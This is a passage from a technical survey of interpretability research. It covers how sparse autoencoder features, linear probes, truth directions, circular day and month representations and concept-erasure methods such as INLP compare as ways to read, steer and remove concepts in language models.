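One of the altered tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. A feature for the phrase and a feature for the room would activate on the same English texts, so the original test could not distinguish them.

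The researchers also had a language model rank the features in these probes by relevance. Dropping the less relevant ones raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks. The alteration had lowered it by much more, so irrelevant features were not the main cause of the drop.

The effect of k, the number of features a probe uses, is more informative about dictionary-sparsity than the comparison with other methods. Probes improved as k increased, and they did better on SAEs with more active features per token. Many of the 113 concepts evidently had no short list of features that fully captured them.

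An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used one dataset and pooled features over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines combine tokens too, which means that much of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

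Wrong labels can make an SAE feature look less accurate than it is. For example, one feature that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of a well-known dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of those labels were wrong. On sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression. On the whole test set, all three did about equally well. The SAE may have isolated a cleaner concept in this case than the one the labels defined.

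### Harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result in 2025 for a concept with practical uses, the intent to get harmful help from a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hardest negative examples contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

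A dense linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The researchers had expected the SAE features to generalise better than the dense probe, because a dense probe has more ways to exploit accidental differences between the classes. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

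The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe was trained on data that the researchers had cleaned with the SAE's help. They had found that only the harmless prompts contained questions by looking at SAE features that differed greatly between the classes, and they removed such clues before training any probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues show that simpler methods can find similar flaws.

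Part of the shortfall came from imperfect reconstruction. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. This probe could use every feature, so sparsity doesn't explain the drop. The SAE had discarded information that mainly mattered for prompts unlike those in the training set.

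Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. The SAE may have missed or distorted some of the relevant directions, or represented accidental clues just as well as the real signal. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few things the model represents. Only this last explanation counts against dictionary-sparsity, and only for this concept. It is compatible with the dense probe's success, because a single direction can be the sum of a hundred dictionary entries for things like weapons, fraud and evasive wording.

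### Choosing the right feature

An SAE can also do badly because researchers pick the wrong feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AXBENCH*, 2025) tested this with concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, using 500 descriptions for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models. They had a language model write texts containing each concept, and the test set included texts that used a related word in a different sense. They also steered the models towards each concept, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

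| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

Using labelled texts, rather than feature descriptions, to choose the SAE feature closed about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and the difference of means. So most of the SAE's poor score was due to bad descriptions. A language model had generated these descriptions, which tend to focus on individual words.

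A single feature's AUROC of 0.917 is limited evidence for dictionary-sparsity. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well, so many of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. The concepts also came from the SAE's own features, so the test left out any concept that the SAE had failed to learn.

Better feature selection using labelled texts did not improve steering in this benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result in May 2026 with a more elaborate procedure. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active mainly on posts with a given tag. They removed rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer Gemma-2-9B, they fixed the chosen feature at a high value while the model wrote. On several forums, this scored about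 as well as LoRA had in the earlier benchmark and far better than the simple steering methods, though prompting still scored higher.

The comparison with LoRA is loose, because LoRA was scored on the benchmark's original concepts, not the tags. The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The new study also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Easier tags do not fully explain the result, though, because steering with features nearly caught up with prompting on the same tags in ratings of how well the text incorporated the concept.

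So some concepts have a single SAE feature that promotes them in the output. Because the procedure kept only the best matches, it cannot show what share of concepts have such a feature. Adding a feature also does not show what happens when one ablates the features aligned with a truth probe.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE divide a concept among several specialised features instead of giving it one, as with a separate "red" feature for each shape. This is called feature splitting. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies images, therefore matches each labelled attribute to a set of features. A probe that uses k features can still recover a split concept if k is at least the number of features it was split into.

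Feature absorption is harder to detect, because the general feature survives but fails to activate on some examples. Suppose a model represents "dog" along a direction d of length 1 and "golden retriever" along a perpendicular direction r of length 1. A text about golden retrievers has the activation d + r. An SAE with one dictionary entry for each direction needs two active features to rebuild it, with an L1 penalty of 2. If the second entry is (d + r)/√2 instead, the SAE needs only one active feature, with a value and L1 penalty of 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The "dog" feature then stays inactive for golden retrievers, even though the model represents them as dogs.

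A probe on that "dog" feature detects poodles but misses retrievers. If the SAE has absorbed "dog" into the features for a hundred breeds, a probe needs all hundred features to recover a concept that occupies one direction in the model.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent this. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors for nested parts of the dictionary, for example the first 100 features, the first 1,000 and all of them. The smallest part has to reconstruct activations on its own, so it tends to learn broad concepts such as "dog".

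A concept spread over many features can be readable from all of them together but not from any single one. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found this in a model that predicts protein structures, not a language model. For strands, one type of protein structure, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the raw activation. In the same part of the model, a probe on all the features together kept about 97% of the raw probe's F1 on such structures. The same pattern would appear if the model itself used a distributed code, so it does not identify the cause.

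### Is the idea wrong, or only the dictionary?

Researchers can use synthetic data to distinguish the two explanations, because they decide whether the data are dictionary-sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the directions formed hierarchies, in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They trained several kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations.

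None of the SAEs recovered the directions perfectly, and their features again made poor probes. Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features best, but their reconstructions were relatively poor. Another type, which selects its features one after another, had better reconstructions, but only because it exploited the interference between features instead of learning the right directions. An SAE can therefore have low reconstruction error without having learned the correct dictionary.

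Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on data made for it is unlikely to work on a real model. Their result also weakens the case against dictionary-sparsity. If SAE probes do badly even on data built to be dictionary-sparse, we would expect them to fail on Gemma whether or not Gemma's concepts are dictionary-sparse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced a similar failure to the SAE's dictionary of learned directions, many of which were wrong. They trained SAEs on synthetic activations in which certain features occurred together, and found that the SAEs did badly on new combinations. The encoder was one possible cause, because it has to find the active features in a single step. The researchers replaced it with a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination for each activation separately. This did not fix the problem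 when the algorithm used the SAE's dictionary, but with the true dictionary it recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried.

Classical methods learned better dictionaries when there were few features, but they too failed when there were many. On real activations from the small model Pythia-70M, a dictionary combined with the slower search did better than a probe on the raw activation. The researchers report that in Gemma-2-2B this combination beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, which is an easier test than beating a probe on the raw activation.

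In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) redefined the features so that each estimates the logarithm of the probability that a concept is present, and applied the sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probability itself. On the same 113 datasets, with 4 to 128 training examples, the new features tended to do better than SAE features, but the difference was not statistically significant. They almost always did better on the eight altered tasks. Both comparisons were with SAEs, so they do not show that the method matches dense probes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes many of the negative findings to curved concepts, which no single direction can capture.

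Weak SAE probes are therefore much stronger evidence against current SAEs than against dictionary-sparsity. They still weaken the case for dictionary-sparsity, because SAEs were expected to provide its main support in language models. The hypothesis is also hard to test if every failure can be blamed on the dictionary. A fairer test would first show that a method recovers known directions from realistic synthetic data, including hierarchies, and then apply it to a language model. If concepts such as harmful intent still needed hundreds of features, that would count against dictionary-sparsity for those concepts. No method has yet been shown to recover known directions from such data at the scale of a language model.

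### Partly dense codes

Some evidence suggests that activations combine a sparse code with a few components that are nearly always present. The most detailed study, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision model. With eight active features per image patch, the SAE accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Most features were active only occasionally, but three were active very often and encoded the patch's position in the image. Some groups of feature directions also overlapped more than one would expect in a dictionary that minimises interference.

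Fel and colleagues conclude that the code is partly dense, and they propose that a patch is better described as a mixture of typical examples, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. A vision model has to represent position in every patch, so the finding may not apply to abstract concepts in text.

SAEs for language models have dense features too. Smith and colleagues report that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs learn some features that are active on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning. The usual L0 penalty does not favour sparse features over dense ones, because one feature that is active on every token adds as much to it as a hundred features that are each active on 1% of tokens. When the team added a term that penalised frequent features more heavily, most features active on more than about 10% of tokens disappeared, and reconstruction became only slightly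 worse. The number of dense features in an SAE therefore depends partly on the penalty.

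## Is a concept one direction, or does it need several dimensions?

Probes and sparse autoencoders both describe a concept with a single direction, which is the probe's weight vector or the autoencoder's dictionary entry for a feature. A concept can differ from this description in three ways, and a linear probe can be accurate in all of them. The concept may need a flat subspace, such as a plane, because its effect on the activation changes with the context. It may have a cone of directions, meaning that several directions, and any mixture of them with positive weights, each change the model's behaviour as the concept would. Or its values may lie along a curved manifold, such as a circle or an arc, so that the direction from one value to the next keeps changing.

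### Truth and negation

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From layer 4 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

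In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained such failures with two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

h = t g + t p s + everything else

where g is a general truth direction and s is a polarity-sensitive one. Among affirmative statements, truth moves the activation along g + s. Among negated statements, it moves the activation along g − s. If g and s are perpendicular, a probe along g + s gives a negated statement the score

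t (‖g‖² − ‖s‖²)

so it gets negated statements backwards whenever s is longer than g. For example, if g is (1, 0) and s is (0, 2), the probe is (1, 2). A true negated statement at (1, −2) scores −3, and a false one at (−1, 2) scores 3. A probe along g alone would classify both kinds correctly. The difference of means, on which mass-mean probing relies, points along g if the dataset has equal numbers of each kind.

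For these statements, tp is 1 whenever the city is in the country named. This is much like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suspect models represent. The direction s is therefore consistent with a stage where the model has linked Paris with France but has not yet applied the negation.

Measurements across layers support this reading. At layer 7 of 32, Poulis and colleagues found that s accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, g accounted for the larger share, and the probe trained on affirmative statements began to work on negated ones. So truth about cities needs a plane at some layers but only a single direction at later ones.

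Whether truth has a consistent direction also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such a direction in only some models, and it was stronger in more capable ones, particularly under negation. However, they examined only one layer per model, so a weak result might mean that the model had not yet applied the negation at that layer.

Even in later layers, the direction for simple facts does not work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore recover truth from the longer lists, but with a different weight vector. The two weight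 vectors may differ only in how they correct for unrelated variation, so this doesn't prove that the model has a second truth direction. Comparing the difference-of-means directions for the two list lengths would be a better test.

### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions that control a model's answers instead of directions that a probe can read. They asked models to judge simple statements with "Yes" or "No" and used gradient descent to find up to five perpendicular directions. They optimised each direction so that adding it to the activations of a false statement would produce "Yes", ablating it from the activations of a true statement would produce "No", and ablating it would barely change responses to unrelated instructions. Earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues had found similar cones of directions for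 refusal.

To test each cone, the researchers drew 64 random mixtures of its directions, ablated each one, and measured how often a true answer became false.

| Answers switched (%) | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
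| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, nearly every direction in a five-dimensional cone switched the answer. The two smaller models did worse, though the erratic scores for Qwen2.5-3B suggest the search itself sometimes failed. The same method found no meaningful cone for sentiment.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means captures only one aspect of truth. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means had a cosine similarity of between 0.12 and 0.23 with the first direction of each cone, and of zero, up to rounding error, with all the others. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so the search procedure probably forced the other directions to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

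Directions perpendicular to the difference of means are doubtful as truth directions, because true and false statements have the same average position along them. Ablating such a direction can't reduce the average difference between true and false statements, but it could still switch answers by making "Yes" less likely for every statement. Because "Yes" always meant "true" in these prompts, the experiment can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for agreement. Asking the models whether each statement is false would separate the two. The result shows that many directions can change the model's answer, which is compatible with truth occupying a single dimension.

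### Days and months on a circle

The best-known evidence against one-dimensional concepts comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first had to define what makes a representation truly multi-dimensional, since any two directions span a plane. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0), and no rotation of the axes removes this dependence. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they vary more or less independently and can be studied separately. Dog breeds with a direction each don't qualify either, because only one breed is active at a time.

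The researchers found the circles without labels, using sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary entries could span a circle's plane, but both would usually have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours more entries, each covering a short arc, with neighbouring entries pointing in similar directions. So the researchers grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the directions of greatest variation. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

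To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10, even though it also has the circles.

In the two capable models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to the point

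(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore carries nearly everything that the later layers need to know about the day. The circle found without labels also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral it was slightly less effective than a circle fitted with labels, but it still worked at layer 6, where the labelled circle from layer 8 had no effect.

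### How models add days and numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating along the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and turns 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. The model computes the sum at the last token around layer 18, but the circle for the answer does not become reliably readable there until layers 22 to 25. The circle at the word "August" identifies the month, but the model doesn't use the circle's geometry to compute the sum.

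The sum itself has several circles. For a number n, linear probes can recover

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 share a point on it, and the one with T = 20 tells those two numbers apart. For T = 2 the sine is always zero, leaving one coordinate that separates even from odd. Together the six periods take up eleven dimensions. Probes for these circles, trained only on addition, could also steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold for this, which suggests that the probes capture only part of what the later layers use.

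### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in three models and found seven separate states instead.

In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two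 hours. With prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed near one day's position and moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along it to a point between the days.

Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at constant speed in layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had earlier reported that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output distributions, which implies a smooth change. Gupta and colleagues reproduced that smooth change only when they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to pull an intermediate point towards a day.

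Part of the step pattern arises because the model scores a discrete set of day names, so the result may not hold for a continuous concept such as colour. But for weekdays, the evidence fits seven points in a plane better than a curved manifold. The concept still needs two dimensions, and a subspace describes it better than a ring.

### Curves, regions and straight-line steering

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a curve. The researchers gave a small Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred the mean and standard deviation. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a curved path.

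A linear probe with one weight vector for each of nine means identified the mean from these activations with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. No single direction works for the whole curve, because the direction that distinguishes neighbouring means changes along it.

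To steer predictions in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 to activations for 300. The predictions reached a mean of 500 but became far too spread out. To see why this can happen, suppose that the activations for 300, 500 and 700 lie on a circular arc at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 is (0.5, 0.5), which is 29% closer to the centre of the arc than any real activation. If later layers compute certainty from distance to the centre, the intervention changes the standard deviation too. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to its original value.

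Sarfati and colleagues then tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and standard deviation by adding one shift for the mean and another for the standard deviation. The predictions did not match the real activations. This counts against the additive form of the hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of one vector per concept. However, the test covered only two numerical quantities in one small model.

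Another approach is to divide the activation space into regions and fit a flat subspace to each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B without labels. Their method describes an activation as

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖ z

where μₖ is the centre of region k, and the columns of Wₖ are ten directions along which activations vary within that region. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, others a broad theme such as films. Many concepts extended over several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three.

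Whether the directions within regions mattered depended on the variable. On a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate and change what a model represents about a place, the region centres alone scored about 86% for continents in Gemma. Adding the directions did not improve that score, and SAE features scored 72%. For a variable that tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out the directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

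Shafran and colleagues steered by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre instead of adding a fixed vector. In Gemma-2-2B, this method scored about twice as high as steering with SAE features, but prompting and the best supervised method scored higher than both. They tested region centres and SAE features on different concepts, each with its own description, so some of the gap could come from easier concepts or better descriptions.

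### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues gave the one-dimensional view its most developed mathematical form. They define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept is linear in the strictest sense if the vector from the first word to the second points the same way in every pair.

Their theory concerns the last layer. Write λ(x) for the activation there and γ(y) for the output vector that scores token y. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the key step as a change of coordinates,

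g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ λ(x)

for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀. The new dot product ℓ(x)·g(y) equals λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀, and the last term is the same for every token. As with the queries and keys in attention, the model's predictions are therefore the same for every A and cannot determine which concepts are perpendicular.

Park and colleagues choose A so that causally separable concepts become perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as gender and language can: "king" can become "queen", "roi" or "reine". The dot product in these coordinates is the causal inner product. Let d be the direction from "king" to "queen" in the new coordinates. Adding αd to the activation changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

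α d·(g(queen) − g(king))

which is positive for positive α. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" change by α d·(g(roi) − g(king)), which is zero because the two concepts are perpendicular. The same direction therefore reads gender and changes it without affecting language. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) accordingly credits the inner product with uniting probing and steering.

Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found such directions in LLaMA-2 7B for gender, translation and the country-capital relation, but not for the part-whole relation. Directions for separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, as the theory requires.

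But random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the findings on perpendicular concepts are therefore trivially true, and reports the same pattern in settings where it should not occur. Park and colleagues also estimate A by whitening, which rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues note that whitening can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

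A later test used hierarchies of concepts. If v is the vector for "animal" and m the vector for "mammal", the theory predicts that m − v is perpendicular to v. This prediction held, but it failed when a random vector r replaced v. That control would have failed whatever the model had learned about animals, because m·r is close to zero for a random r in high dimensions, which makes (m − r)·r close to −‖r‖², not zero.

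This objection undermines perpendicularity as evidence, but not the finding that word pairs for one concept share a direction. Random differences in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so consistent alignment is strong evidence of a shared direction. The theory's narrow scope is a more lasting limitation. It covers only the last layer and doesn't apply to concepts without natural opposites, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

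### Is a circle still linear?

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can argue that a circular representation is linear too, because two weighted sums of the model's activations recover its coordinates. Engels and colleagues agree, and call the circle non-linear only in the sense that its subspace has more than one dimension.

A linear probe can also recognise each day separately. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), and the other days are further left. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. But it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and no single direction preserves the order of the whole week.

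The reply is correct, but it makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy unless someone fixes the number of dimensions in advance. Any seven points lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions, so the discovery is that the days lie in two dimensions, not that they lie in some linear subspace. The reply also doesn't justify steering along a straight line, because the plane includes the centre of the circle and the gaps between the days, and identifying the plane doesn't show which of its points the model can interpret.

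Different results therefore rule out different forms of the hypothesis. The last row of this table adds a case from Lee and colleagues' survey, in which recurrent networks represent a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. A flat boundary can't separate an inner layer from one that surrounds it.

| Result | What it refutes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores on negated statements | One truth direction works at every layer | One direction for simple facts in later layers |
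| Truth cones | Only one direction can change the verdict | Truth occupies one dimension |
| Circles for days and numbers | Every concept occupies one dimension | Every concept lies in a small linear subspace |
| Curves for inferred means | One direction reads and steers over the whole range | Linear probes for each value |
| Concentric layers in recurrent networks | Every concept is linearly decodable | Linear decodability in transformers |

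Describing a concept may take a different number of dimensions than erasing it. The circles and curves all represent quantities or positions in a cycle, and Engels and colleagues say they don't know why their search found so few other interpretable examples. The case for more than one dimension is much weaker for yes-or-no concepts such as truth.

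## Can a single concept be isolated and removed?

A linear probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers remove the concept from the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. The removal has to be complete, meaning that the concept can no longer be read, and selective, meaning that other concepts survive. If it is incomplete, an unchanged output may only mean that the model read the concept from what was left. If it is not selective, a changed output may be due to the loss of something else. (Selectivity in this sense has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.)

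### Amnesic probing and INLP

The best-known version of this test is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well it still predicted words. Their removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe as a loop:

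1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's weight vector. If w has length 1, this turns h into h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one direction.

Amnesic probing also needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, because deleting anything from an activation does some damage. The other gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the layers after the intervention. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

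With all the words visible in the input, BERT predicted 94% of them correctly. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin had almost no effect on BERT's predictions, although a linear probe had detected it with 85% accuracy (always guessing the most common label would give 59%). BERT apparently does not use this information at the layer tested. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property.

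INLP was much worse at isolating grammatical relations such as subject and object. It removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so the result is very weak evidence about grammatical relations.

### The refit test

Many studies ablate only the weight vector of a single probe. Jiang tested whether this removes the concept by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The experiments used small networks trained on three tasks: parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd), bracket nesting depth, and the combined effect of a series of permutations. In a small Mamba model, the original parity probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and the new probe reached 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

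The ablation could still damage the model. In small transformers trained on nesting depth, it reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, while the new probe's accuracy did not fall. Jiang shows how this can happen with a layer that stores the concept y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe that reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). If later layers also read the first coordinate, the output collapses even though the concept is still there. If they read the second, the output stays the same even though the model depends on the concept. So neither result shows whether the model needs the concept.

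Jiang then replaced single-direction ablation with INLP in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, both fine-tuned on parity. Removing the INLP directions eliminated 0.71 of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba's, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated less than 0.03. Ablating one direction had barely lowered either model's accuracy, so the two methods suggest opposite conclusions about whether the models depend on parity at that layer.

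The figures are rough. Jiang stopped INLP after removing 256 directions, a third of the layer's dimensions, when new probes still averaged 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. The damage also varied widely between four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. On nesting depth, removing 256 random directions lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42, so the larger loss from INLP is harder to interpret. In one run of the small Mamba model, parity became unreadable after INLP removed 23 directions, but the model still solved the task, so it did not need the parity information that had been readable at that layer.

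### Why INLP takes so many rounds

The number of INLP rounds needed to remove a concept may not equal the number of dimensions it occupies. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred dimensions from rounds for gender in GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before INLP and was at chance after 35 rounds, so they concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

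The two-coordinate example of truth and formality shows why this doesn't follow. Truth changes the activation only along (1, 0), but the best weight vector is (0.81, −0.59). Ablating this vector leaves the position along the perpendicular direction, (0.59, 0.81), where true statements still average 0.59 and false ones −0.59. Formality blurs the difference, but a new probe still classifies about 61% of statements correctly. A second round of INLP would remove this direction too, leaving nothing of the activation. Ablating the difference-of-means direction, δ, instead leaves only the second coordinate, which carries no information about truth, so accuracy falls to 50% in one step.

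Ablating a weight vector whose cosine similarity with δ is c leaves 1 − c² of the squared length of δ. For the LLaMA probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas, with a typical cosine of about 0.30, about 91% would remain. If every round of INLP removed 9% of what was left, about a tenth of the original squared length would remain after 25 rounds.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this on the same word vectors. Ablating δ once, which they call mean projection, lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to lower it that much. Mean projection also did less damage to the rest of the space. For 40 random words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while INLP changed 43.

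INLP's extra rounds raised the correlation between the word vectors and human judgments of similarity from 0.37 to 0.49. This improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with removing subtler traces of gender, since mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the correlation to 0.48 on average.

### The gender puzzle in GPT-2

The same problem once made it unclear how language models store concepts. A researcher trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from the middle of GPT-2. Ablating the classifier's weight vector lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed what GPT-2 wrote. GPT-2's use of gender got worse only after iterative nullspace projection (INLP) had removed more than five dimensions, which suggested that gender was spread over many dimensions.

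But RLACE, an adversarial method that trains the projection and the classifier against each other, found a single direction whose ablation lowered accuracy to about 50% and sometimes caused GPT-2 to write "she" where "he" was appropriate. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the classifier's weight vector.

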